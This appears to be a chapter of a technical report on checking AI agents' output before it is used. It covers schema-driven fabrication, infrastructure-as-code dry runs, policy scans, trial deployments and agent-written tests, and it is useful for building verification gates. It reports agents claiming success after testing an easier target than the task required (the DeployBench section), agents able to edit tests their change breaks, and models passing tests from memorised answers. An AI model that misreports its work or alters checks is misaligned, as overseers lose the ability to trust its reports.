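A schema can cause the fabrication that a gate is supposed to stop. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a field for the mood of the replies, it invented one in all 40. When the schema also allowed the answer "insufficient evidence", the model never invented a reaction.

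That option did not help every model. Nine open models still invented reactions in 60 to 100 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90 percent. Constrained decoding made no difference to the five open models that Usman tested with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose. A validator would reject that honest answer as malformed.

Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a second test, the source was a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. Every required field with a fixed list should therefore include a value for missing information. A gate can treat that value as unresolved and pass the record to a person.

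### Testing the values themselves

A stronger gate compares the values with something outside the record. For the refund, it would look up the order number in the shop's database and find no such order. It should also compare the other details, because an agent could submit another customer's order number. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety rules before carrying it out. With the schema enforced, 16.2 percent of the four models' outputs had an error involving something not on the menu, which a look-up should catch. The look-up would not catch Qwen3's mistake of putting avocado on both bowls in an order for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado".

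Look-ups need separate code for each kind of identifier. They also need read access to live data, since an old copy of the database causes the same false rejections as an old package list. This effort is most worthwhile for actions that change something. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, treats an invented value as more serious when the tool changes records than when it only searches them.

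For a short list such as a menu, programmers can put the permitted values in the schema itself. But combining this with constrained decoding could hide the model's mistake. A model that would have written "pineapple", which isn't on the menu, has to choose something that is, so the record contains a real item that the customer didn't order.

A gate can also recompute figures. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX.AI that adds up an invoice's lines, compares the sum with the stated subtotal, reconciles the tax with the total and checks that the invoice date comes before the due date. These checks need little computing, but they must allow for rounding, and an unusual discount could trigger a false rejection. They also miss an invented invoice whose figures add up. The paper gives only illustrative results,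 so the detection rate is unknown.

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example of an error that recomputing can miss. An invoice is dated February 12, 2024 and is for $1,530.00, but the extracted record has the date 2024-02-31 and the amount 1530.50. A simple pattern for digits would accept the date, but a check against the calendar would reject it. Only a comparison with the invoice reveals the wrong amount, because the text lists no items to add up.

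This third method, matching each value to the source text, works best when values have a standard form. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal citations from Italian tax judgments. A parser then converted the citations in both the judgment and the model's output to standard identifiers, and the system deleted any of the model's citations that did not appear in the judgment. The extraction cost about $0.0035 per judgment, and the comparison needed no further model calls. A match shows that the judgment contains the citation, but not that the judge relied on it for the point in question.

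Other values rarely match exactly. An agent may correctly turn "Chicago O'Hare" into the airport code "ORD", which EVA-Bench accepts but a plain text search would reject. Fuzzy matching accepts text that is nearly the same, which allows for small spelling differences but is risky with numbers. "25 to 35" and "15 to 35" share seven of their eight characters, so a rule that requires 80 percent similarity would accept the wrong age range.

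Converting documents to text causes further errors. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared passages that a model had quoted from papers with the text of the PDFs. At a similarity threshold of 80 percent, 7.7 percent of the results counted as hallucinations. Excluding passages that explained tables and figures lowered this to 1.4 percent, so many of the rejected passages may have been genuine.

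An extracted value can be wrong even when its quotation is correct. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a small model extracted the settings of physics simulations from published papers. Of the 475 fields it extracted, 473 had matching text in the source, but only 95.3 percent of the 169 numbers followed correctly from their quotations.

Small error rates add up across a record. If a check wrongly rejects 1 percent of good values, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18 percent of good records with 20 fields. The model's errors add up in the same way. Goh and Mueller found that GPT-5 got 97.9 percent of fields right when extracting personal data, but only 46 percent of its records were completely correct. A gate can reduce the reviewer's work by showing which field failed and the passage it should have matched.

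## Dry runs and trial deployments

Agents also write *infrastructure as code*, the text files that many companies use to describe servers, databases and networks so that a tool can create them. HashiCorp's Terraform works with many cloud companies through plug-ins. CloudFormation does the same job for Amazon Web Services (AWS) alone, and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, takes its instructions from similar files.

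These files usually describe the desired result, and the tool works out the steps. A small mistake in a file can expose a database to the internet or delete it. The usual checks run in sequence, starting with those that only read the file and ending with a trial run that creates real infrastructure.

### One file and its faults

Suppose a user asks for a small web server and the agent writes this Terraform file:

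```
variable "owner" {}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0f3c9a7be21d46580"
  instance_type = "t3.micro"
  auto_restart  = true
  tags          = { owner = var.owner }
}
```

The file defines one AWS virtual server of size `t3.micro`. The server starts from the disk image with the given ID and is labeled with the owner's name, which someone has to supply when Terraform runs. The user's company also requires encrypted disks. The layout is fine, but the file has four problems, and a different check finds each one.

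| Problem | First check that finds it |
|---|---|
| Terraform has no server setting called `auto_restart` | Schema check |
| Nobody has supplied a value for `owner` | Dry run |
| Nothing in the file encrypts the disk | Policy check |
| The agent invented the image ID | Trial deployment |

The setting and the image ID are both fabricated. Detecting that the setting is fabricated takes seconds, but detecting it for the image ID can require starting a server.

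### Format and schema checks

A format check confirms that a tool can parse the file. It needs only the file, takes less than a second and carries no risk, but it doesn't show whether the things the file refers to exist. Many format checkers also enforce style, so they reject some valid files. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested six models, all now old, on 153 CloudFormation tasks in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*. Extra spaces inside brackets, which the format allows, caused 2.92 percent of all the errors their checks reported. A gate should fix spacing itself instead of rejecting the file.

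The schema check comes next. `terraform validate` compares the file with the schema in the cloud company's plug-in, which lists every type of resource (such as a server or a storage bucket) and the settings each one accepts. In the example, it reports `auto_restart` as an unexpected argument. CloudFormation users run a similar tool, cfn-lint. Neither tool needs a login to the cloud account, but Terraform must first download the version of the plug-in that the project uses.

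This check can find unsupported elements in infrastructure code, much as a registry look-up can find packages that don't exist. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Terraform files for 458 tasks. Terraform's technical checks rejected 288 of the files and reported 774 errors. The researchers then searched the AWS plug-in's change history to see whether the unsupported elements were outdated or invented.

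| Unsupported element | Errors | Invented | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 326 | 309 | 17 |
| Block (a group of settings) | 104 | 102 | 2 |
| Resource type | 44 | 44 | 0 |

Invented elements thus account for 455 of the 774 errors, or 59 percent. That share may be slightly too high, because Nekrasov and colleagues counted an element as invented if the change history did not record its deprecation, which could include a real setting in the wrong place.

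Newer models make fewer of these errors. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) collected 510 files from each of seven models. `terraform validate` passed 85.3 percent of the files from GPT-5.4, 80.4 percent from Claude Opus 4 and 78.6 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Files from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 failed mostly because they referred to resources they never declared. Gemini often used settings that AWS's plug-in had dropped in an earlier version, so some of its files might have passed in an older project.

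A schema check can't catch the invented image ID, because the schema only requires that field to be text. The check also ignores missing values such as `owner`, since a user normally supplies them later.

### The dry run

`terraform plan` compares the file with what already exists. It reads Terraform's record of the resources it has created, queries the cloud provider for their current state, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. In the example, once someone has supplied an owner and removed `auto_restart`, the list contains only a new server.

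The list is more informative when a system already exists. Changing one line in a file can force Terraform to delete a database and create a new one. The plan shows this clearly, though it is easy to miss in the file. A gate can therefore stop any plan that deletes data and send it to a person. Terraform can also save a plan and later carry out exactly that plan, but it won't run the plan if its record of the system has changed since. This prevents Terraform from making changes other than the ones the reviewer approved.

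Some values, such as the new server's network address, don't exist until AWS creates the server, so the plan marks them as unknown. Planning also doesn't test whether AWS would accept the request. AWS might reject it because the image ID doesn't exist, the account has reached its limit on servers, or the login lacks permission to create them.

A dry run needs a login that can read the account, and it takes longer the more resources already exist. None of the studies in this section timed it separately, but *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) gives a rough upper limit. GPT-4o took 98 seconds per task on average, including the checks, to write a Terraform file and, if necessary, repair it up to three times using the checks' error messages.

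Planning also carries some risk, because a Terraform file can contain an instruction to run an outside program during planning and use its output. A gate should therefore plan an agent's file on an isolated machine, with a login that can read the account but not change it.

CloudFormation's dry run is a *change set*, which lists the changes that a new template (CloudFormation's name for such a file) would make to an existing system. For a new system, it lists everything as an addition. As with Terraform, the real update can still fail because of a limit or a missing permission.

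Kubernetes offers two kinds of dry run. The client-side version checks the request on the user's own machine, while the server-side version sends it to the live system, which applies its usual rules but doesn't store the request. The server-side version is the better check, but it requires the same permissions as a real change, so anyone who stole the login it uses could alter the live system. A server-side dry run can't show whether a machine has room for the program, because Kubernetes assigns programs to machines only after storing the request. It also rejects some valid changes. If an agent's files create a new namespace (a named compartment) and put a program in it, the dry run rejects the program because the namespace doesn't exist yet.

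### Plans that fail for lack of information

Many files that pass the schema check fail the dry run, often for reasons other than errors in the files. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested models on repairing security problems in Terraform files. Of 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 87 passed `terraform validate` but only 38 passed `terraform plan`.

Repairs passed planning in 24 of the 28 files where the researchers had inserted a single fault, but in only 14 of the 68 files from real projects. Many of the real projects could not be planned even before the repair, because the test environment lacked things they depended on. When Alsaid and colleagues added supporting material, 45 of the 68 passed planning and were then compared with the original plan.

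A gate can avoid this mistake by also running the plan on the version from before the agent's change. If that fails with the same error, the problem is probably in the environment, and the right verdict is "unresolved".

Missing values are another common cause of failure. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, 2,132 files passed validation, but 413 of them failed planning. Of those, 346 failed because the researchers had not supplied a value for a variable the file declared, such as `owner`. The other 67 files, 3.1 percent of those planned, failed for other reasons. Missing values may also have hidden further faults in some of the 346.

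Teams normally leave such values open so that they can use one file for both their test and live systems. Vargas and colleagues accidentally showed that a gate can fail files for this. When their prompt included an example file written in that style, the number of GPT-5.4's files that passed planning fell from 185 to 133, while the number that passed validation hardly changed. A gate should supply a file of test values, or hold the artifact as unresolved and name the missing value.

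Missing files cause the same problem. In Jouini's study, four tasks failed planning with every single-attempt method because they needed a zip file that the test environment did not contain. But agents also sometimes refer to files they failed to create, so the gate has to check whether the agent was supposed to create the missing file.

### Policy checks

A policy check tests the file or its plan against rules such as "every disk must be encrypted". Teams can write their own rules for Open Policy Agent or use scanners such as Checkov and Trivy, which come with hundreds of ready-made ones. Checking the plan is usually better than checking the file, because Terraform has already filled in the variables. The check needs no further access to the cloud account and creates nothing there. The main drawback is that someone has to choose and maintain the rules.

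A rule detects only what its author thought to look for. Alsaid and colleagues give the example of a Kubernetes rule against programs that run with the setting `privileged: true`, which gives a program broad control over its machine. An agent could replace that setting with a capability called `SYS_ADMIN`, which gives the program much of the same power, and the file would pass.

Models do badly when a gate enforces every ready-made rule. Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov on their models' final templates, which passed 75.3 percent of the individual rules on average. Only 8.4 percent of the templates passed every rule that applied to them. (One passage of the paper gives 9.0 percent. A third figure, 20.2 percent, also counts templates to which no rule applied.)

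Vargas and colleagues ran two scanners on the same files, and the results differed widely. With the most detailed security instructions, 124 of 134 files by Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy, which the researchers had set to ignore minor findings, but only 31 passed Checkov. The Checkov rules that the models broke most often require storage buckets to send event notifications and keep a copy in a second region. Many projects need neither, and the second copy costs money. The failures therefore do not show that more than 90 percent of the templates were unsafe.

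Old problems in a file can also lead to false rejections. Alsaid and colleagues told the models to fix one finding and leave unrelated parts of the file alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the finding in 80 of 96 repairs, but only 10 repairs left the file with no Checkov findings at all. A gate that required a clean scan would have rejected most of the repairs that did what the researchers asked. As with Pyright's warnings, the gate should block only new findings and any old ones that the agent was asked to remove. It should also enforce only a short list of rules that the organisation cares about.

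### Why stronger models fail later

Jouini ran 186 Terraform tasks through a schema check, a dry run and a policy check. Each task had its own policies, which tested whether the file contained what the task required. A file that failed one check did not go on to the next.

| Model | Failed schema check | Failed dry run | Failed policy check | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
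| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly the best of these models, but it had the most policy failures because more of its files reached the policy check. The check received 144 files from GPT-5.4 and 95 from GPT-4o, and it rejected 19 percent of each group. Jouini calls this "failure promotion". A team that switches to a stronger model may see more policy rejections even though the work has improved, so it should calculate each check's failure rate from the files that reach it.

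GPT-5.4's better knowledge of Terraform did not reduce its failure rate at the policy check, and the rules may explain why. In a later test where GPT-4o could consult documentation and repair its files, only 14 files failed at the policy check, and 11 of those tasks passed when Jouini showed the model the text of the rules. The rules required specific resource names, such as "example" for a storage bucket, that the task descriptions did not mention. Jouini traces the other three failures to mistakes in the rules.

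All 14 rejections therefore seem to have been false. The same rules may also explain some of GPT-5.4's 28 policy failures, though Jouini did not test this. Nekrasov and colleagues had found similar problems in the benchmark that Jouini's tasks come from. They corrected 117 of its 458 policy scripts because they contained errors or accepted only one way of doing the task.

Only 59 percent of the benchmark's own reference answers passed `terraform plan` when Nekrasov and colleagues first ran them. Some of these answers were faulty or out of date, so not every failure was a false rejection. Still, the result suggests that a team should run a gate on files that already work in its live system before turning the gate on. Any rejection there points to a problem with the gate or its environment. The team should also give the agent the text of its rules.

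### Trial deployment

The most thorough check is to create the equipment in a separate account, test it and delete it. In the example, AWS would refuse to start the server because its image doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues also list services that AWS doesn't offer in every region and resources that depend on one another in ways a schema check misses.

In their results, 42.7 percent of the templates that passed the format and schema checks still failed on deployment. Some failed because the model had invented a value, such as the name of a login key, and AWS returned an error because the value did not exist. The most common error was a missing value, often one that the task description had not given.

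Current models still produce files that pass cfn-lint but fail on deployment. In *Mono2Sls* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents converted six web applications to run on AWS. When a single agent did the whole job, using either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek-V3.2, all six results passed the static checks but only three deployed. The faults included incorrect settings for the user login service and valid but wrong definitions of the application's web addresses.

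In another version of the experiment, with several agents but no central plan, one program needed a setting that the template never passed to it. cfn-lint could not find this fault because it reads only the template. A script that compares the settings in the template with those the code uses could find it without a deployment.

Testing in an empty account also causes false rejections. Zhang and colleagues built their set of tasks from published templates, many of them from AWS's own sample libraries. Deployment testing reduced 465 templates that had passed cfn-lint to 200, a loss of 57 percent. Common causes of failure were missing networks, missing values and dependencies on other systems. That loss is larger than the 42.7 percent for the models' templates, so a failed deployment in an empty account is weak evidence by itself of the quality of an agent's work. The test account needs the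 same networks and shared services that the template will use in the live system.

A successful trial deployment is also limited evidence. Some deployed systems return an error to every request, so Chen and colleagues counted a deployment as successful only if its programs responded properly. Even in the single agent's successful deployments, only about 34 percent of the tests of the applications' behaviour passed. A template can also deploy successfully without meeting the requirements. Zhang and colleagues checked the final templates for 51 tasks against an expert's list, and only 25.2 percent included every required resource and setting. A dry run is the better check of what the file would do to a live database full of records, because a deployment to an empty account doesn't show this.

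### What a trial deployment costs

AWS charges for most resources for as long as they exist, and some databases take ten minutes or more to start. A test system may also send real emails or contact other companies' services. CloudFormation makes cleanup easier by grouping resources so that a user can delete them together. A failed Terraform run can leave behind resources that AWS keeps charging for. The test account should therefore have a spending alert, narrow permissions and automatic cleanup.

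Nekrasov and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, LocalStack, which imitates AWS on an ordinary computer. They didn't need an AWS account and couldn't create real resources by accident. But LocalStack doesn't cover every AWS service, and an imitation may accept a request that AWS would refuse.

Another option is to test the template itself. In *SWE-InfraBench*, Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues at AWS (2026) describe deployment as slow and resource-intensive, so their tests instead check whether the template contains the right resources, permissions and connections. This saves computing time, but the tests take labour to write. An experienced engineer could produce about five tasks with tests per day, even with language models writing the first drafts.

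A look-up may be enough to catch invented identifiers. A gate can check whether an image ID, login key or network exists in AWS without starting a server, which would catch the last fault in the example within seconds. It makes sense to run look-ups on every file and keep trial deployments for new systems and risky changes.

### Software that starts but doesn't work

Deployment can also mean getting existing software to run on a new machine. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 tasks of this kind. In each task, an agent received a research paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and had to install everything the code needed to run one of the paper's experiments. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 51.0 percent of the tasks, and the worst, GPT-5.4-Mini, completed 7.8 percent.

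Wang and colleagues then tried to run a shortened version of the experiment on each machine. A generic check searched the output for signs of trouble, such as crashes and missing packages. If it found none, a check written for that task looked for the files or other results that the experiment should produce.

| Check that caught the failure | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: crash | 45 | 24.9% |
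| Generic: missing package | 32 | 17.7% |
| Generic: code did not compile | 5 | 2.8% |
| Task-specific | 99 | 54.7% |
| Total | 181 | 100% |

The generic check thus detected 45.3 percent of the failed set-ups, so a gate that checked only for crashes would have passed more than half of them.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before running out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these cases and partial success in 32. In 86 of the 102, the agent had run a script, a program or a command from the software as a test, but often this was the wrong target or an easier one than the task required. In the other 16, it had done only something trivial, such as importing a package or displaying a help page.

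In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the package for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new job, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The AdaLoRA paper's experiment uses a real language model, which requires another package that the agent had not installed, so the researchers' check, which ran the paper's training script, failed at once.

That check shows how to keep a trial run short. The researchers cut training to 64 examples and three steps, so the run finished within minutes, but it still loaded the real model and used both main parts of the method. The check also required a new output file that only one of those parts produces, so a toy example could not pass.

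Someone has to design such a check for each task. Wang and colleagues first got every experiment working themselves, then wrote the check and a script that rebuilt the working set-up from scratch. All 51 rebuilt set-ups passed, so none of the checks rejects everything. But each task had only one known working set-up, so the test can't show how often the checks would reject a different one that also works. A team that deploys the same few systems every week only has to design the checks once, but designing one for unfamiliar software can take longer than installing it.

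## Running tests, including tests the agent wrote

A dry run shows what a change would do to a system, but not whether a program gives the right answers. Software teams check that with tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with an expected value.

### How a test suite works as a gate

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, describe a real bug in a Java library. The function `StringUtils.equals` should report whether two pieces of text have the same characters, but it returned "false" for two copies of "abc" if one was a `String` and the other a `StringBuilder`, which are different Java types for text.

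If an agent submits a fix for this bug, a gate can check it in three steps:

1. Run a new test on the old code. The test expects "true" for the two copies of "abc", so it should fail.
2. Apply the agent's change and run the new test again. It should now pass.
3. Run the project's older tests, such as one that expects "false" for "abc" and "xyz". Every test that passed before the change should still pass.

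Without the first step, the gate could accept a test that has nothing to do with the bug. The test also has to fail for the right reason, since a missing package would make it fail too.

The gate should take the older tests from the project's own copy, because an agent can edit or delete a test that its change breaks. Some changes require new expected values in older tests, so a person should look at any edits to them.

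### Weak, over-specific and flaky tests

A test can be faulty in three main ways, each of which causes a different error at the gate.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The test checks only that `equals` returns something | Bad changes pass |
| Over-specific | The test requires the fix to use a helper function with a particular name | Good changes fail |
| Flaky | The test needs a website that is sometimes down | The verdict depends partly on luck |

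Flaky tests are a bigger problem in large suites. If each of 1,000 tests has a 0.1 percent chance of failing at random, a correct change has a 63 percent chance of failing at least one. A gate should therefore rerun a failed test and treat the outcome as unresolved if the results differ.

Weak tests are harder to notice because nothing fails. PatchDiff, a tool that compares the behaviour of two patches, can expose some of the bad changes that pass weak tests. Even a strong suite doesn't cover everything maintainers care about, and they reject some changes that pass every test.

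### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests that people have reviewed carefully can still be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which a model must fix without seeing the tests that grade its work. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and some of the answers were in models' training data.

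OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately.

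In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so these problems could account for much of what the best model still got wrong. But OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so flaws are probably less common among the other 362.

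The leaked answers made the scores harder to interpret, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an over-specific test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them failed any solution without a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django, a framework for building websites.

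The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are incompatible software versions and tests that need network access.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's problems are broken. For 9.4 percent of the problems, the most common complaint from the engineers who reviewed them was that the tests checked too little.

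### How well agents' tests judge patches

Many teams have no ready-made test for a new bug, so the agent has to write one. *SWEPatchTest*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how well such tests distinguish correct from incorrect patches. It has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 candidate patches, of which 27,749 are correct. The patches come from earlier attempts by agents using many models.

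For each task, an agent writes a test suite for the reported bug. The benchmark then runs the suite on the faulty program, the project's own fix (the reference patch) and every candidate patch. It calculates four rates:

- The *reference recognition rate* is the share of tasks where the suite fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference patch.
- The *wrong-patch detection rate* is the share of a task's incorrect patches that the suite rejects, averaged over all tasks.
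- The *correct-patch acceptance rate* is the share of a task's correct patches that the suite accepts, averaged in the same way.
- The *joint validation rate* is the share of tasks where the suite recognises the reference patch, rejects every incorrect patch and accepts every correct one.

Five of the configurations scored as follows:

| Model | Reference recognised | Wrong patches detected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation |
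|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

GPT-5.6-sol had the best joint rate, but got every verdict right on only 57 of the 619 tasks. Its small lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance.

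The joint rate is very strict because a single wrong verdict fails a task, and a task has 133 candidate patches on average. A gate usually judges one patch at a time, so the detection and acceptance rates are more useful for choosing a gate. If 20 of 100 patches were bad, then at these rates GPT-5.6-sol's tests would pass about 2 bad patches and 40 good ones, while Claude Opus 5's would pass about 3 bad and 53 good. About 5 percent of the patches that reach the reviewer would be bad in either case, but Claude Opus 5's tests would let through about a third more good patches.

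These rates may understate how well the tests work on everyday bugs, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that agents found easy to reproduce. Runs without a clear verdict also count against the tests, so GPT-5.6-sol's suites may not have rejected every correct patch they failed to accept. Its acceptance rate also depended heavily on the source of the task, and was 79.19 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual but 34.26 percent on DeepSWE, a set of longer engineering tasks.

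Training can make a model better at both detecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones. A small Qwen model trained only on bug-fixing examples detected 20.75 percent of wrong patches and accepted 25.28 percent of correct ones. After further training on test-writing examples, selected for how well the tests judged patches, those rates rose to 72.14 and 51.62 percent. The model also became slightly better at fixing bugs.

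### One suite that made both mistakes

One task comes from Caddy, a web server. Its `default_bind` setting determines which network addresses the server uses, and a bug stopped the server from starting if a user listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol's test suite correctly failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference patch.

But unlike the project's official tests, the suite did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also rejected a correct patch for not giving an error message when the list of addresses was empty, which neither the bug report nor the official tests required. Across all the candidate patches for this task, the suite rejected 66.2 percent of the incorrect ones and accepted 49.1 percent of the correct ones.

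The bug report doesn't mention the order of the addresses either. The patch that slipped through is therefore incorrect only by the standard of the official tests, and a user might have been happy with it. The same caution applies to the whole benchmark, because *SWEPatchTest* labels patches correct or incorrect solely by whether they pass the official tests.

Of the 619 tasks, 342 come from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark in which OpenAI found many broken problems. Before the selection for difficulty, a language model and human reviewers removed tasks with weak or over-specific official tests, which reduced the Pro tasks from 731 to 461. Some broken tasks may remain, so some of the agents' apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels.

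Tests are less likely to reject correct patches if they check what a program does rather than how it does it. In a task from the database Redis, a script produced a number in the wrong format. One correct patch changed the code that handles scripts, and another changed a number-conversion routine in a different file. A test that runs a script and checks the stored number would accept both patches, while a test that looks for a call to a particular function could reject one.

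### Tests that preserve a bug

A team checking a new fix has no reference patch to compare it with. If the same agent writes the fix and the test, both can rest on the same misunderstanding. The test will then fail on the old code and pass on the new code even though the fix is wrong.

Tests written from faulty code can also expect the faulty result, as in the leap-year example. When Zhao and colleagues gave a model the faulty version of `StringUtils.equals` and asked for tests, the model wrote one that expects "false" for the two copies of "abc". That test passes on the faulty code and will fail once someone fixes the bug.

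Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

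| Type of test | On faulty code | On correct code | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 8–17% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | Most of the rest, together with invalid tests |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | See above |

So the tests were more likely to protect a fault than to reveal it. Many test-writing tools make this worse by keeping only tests that pass on the current code, which discards every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the tests that reveal faults only because they also kept some tests that still failed after six rounds of revision.

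A fault-enforcing test fails when someone later corrects the fault, so it wrongly rejects the correction. After several more changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of these tests still passed only on the faulty code. A team can reduce the risk by having a different agent write the tests from the original request, before it sees the fix. When one of those tests fails, someone should find out whether the code or the test is wrong before the agent changes either.

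However, agents' tests are not necessarily worse than people's. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, studied a software-analysis tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built over several weeks. Claude had written most of the tool's tests on its own initiative. For each test in a sample, Leith undid the code change that had come with it and ran the test again. Claude's tests failed, as they should, in 96.6 percent of cases, compared with 97.7 percent for the mostly human-written tests in Django and 95.4 percent for those in pandas.

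Most of the misses were weak tests. In one, the change had replaced a broad rule for recognising a type of data with a more precise one. The test's example satisfied both rules, so the test still passed after the change was undone.

This result is compatible with the worse ones. Leith assumed the finished code was correct and did not try other correct solutions, so the method can't reveal tests that preserve a bug or reject a different valid fix. The result shows that Claude's tests are good at detecting later changes that undo the work, which is the purpose of a project's older tests.

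### Planting faults to measure a suite

A team can measure its test suite before trusting it as a gate. *Mutation testing* makes small changes to a working program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. In the usual terminology, which *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) sets out, the tests have "killed" a mutant if their results differ from those for the original program. Otherwise the mutant "survives". The mutation score is

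killed mutants / all mutants.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a mutant changes "50 or more" to "more than 50". Tests with orders of $30 and $80 give the same results for both versions, so the mutant survives. This shows that the tests are missing a case for an order of exactly $50.

The score estimates how often a suite catches small faults, but not how often it rejects correct programs. The software behind *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) first runs each test twice on the unaltered program and removes any test that fails. This eliminates plainly wrong tests and some flaky ones. The remaining tests might still reject a different correct program, so a team should also run the suite on several solutions known to be correct.

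No particular score shows that a test suite is good enough. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them. In Leith's study, when the mutants altered only code from the same change as the test, individual tests killed 53.2 percent of them for Claude's tool, compared with 48.0 percent for Django and 45.0 percent for pandas, two of the most widely used Python projects.

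Mutation scores, which measure the share of deliberately introduced faults that tests catch, are more informative for comparing models. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java functions with known bugs, some from the faulty code and some from the corrected code. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests caught more of the introduced faults also detected more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.863 (1 would be perfect). The correlation was weak among sets of tests from the same model. A team can therefore use mutation scores to choose a model for writing tests, but they are a poor way to decide which of that model's test suites to trust.

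Mutation testing also assumes that the original program is correct. The tests have to pass on the unaltered code, which rules out any test that reveals an existing bug.

### Mutation testing at Meta

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses mutants to find bugs in proposed changes. A language model reads a change and its description, lists ways the change could go wrong, and creates a mutant of the old program for each. It then writes tests that pass on the old program and fail on a mutant. The system runs these tests on the proposed change, and a failure may indicate a bug.

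This method flagged at least one possible bug in 7.9 percent of changes. An older Meta system that also used mutants, but wrote its tests without seeing the change, did so in 1.6 percent. Most of these possible bugs were not real bugs, because a test can also fail when a change alters the program's behaviour on purpose. Meta therefore filtered the results with rules and language models, which reduced human review by about 70 percent.

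Meta's researchers then contacted engineers about 41 possible bugs. The engineers confirmed 8, of which 4 would have caused serious failures. About four out of five alerts were not confirmed as bugs, which would be a poor record for a gate that blocks changes automatically. But engineers only received a short message about whether the new behaviour was intended, and they could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. The results don't include bugs that the tests missed, so the detection rate is unknown.

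### Running time and computing cost

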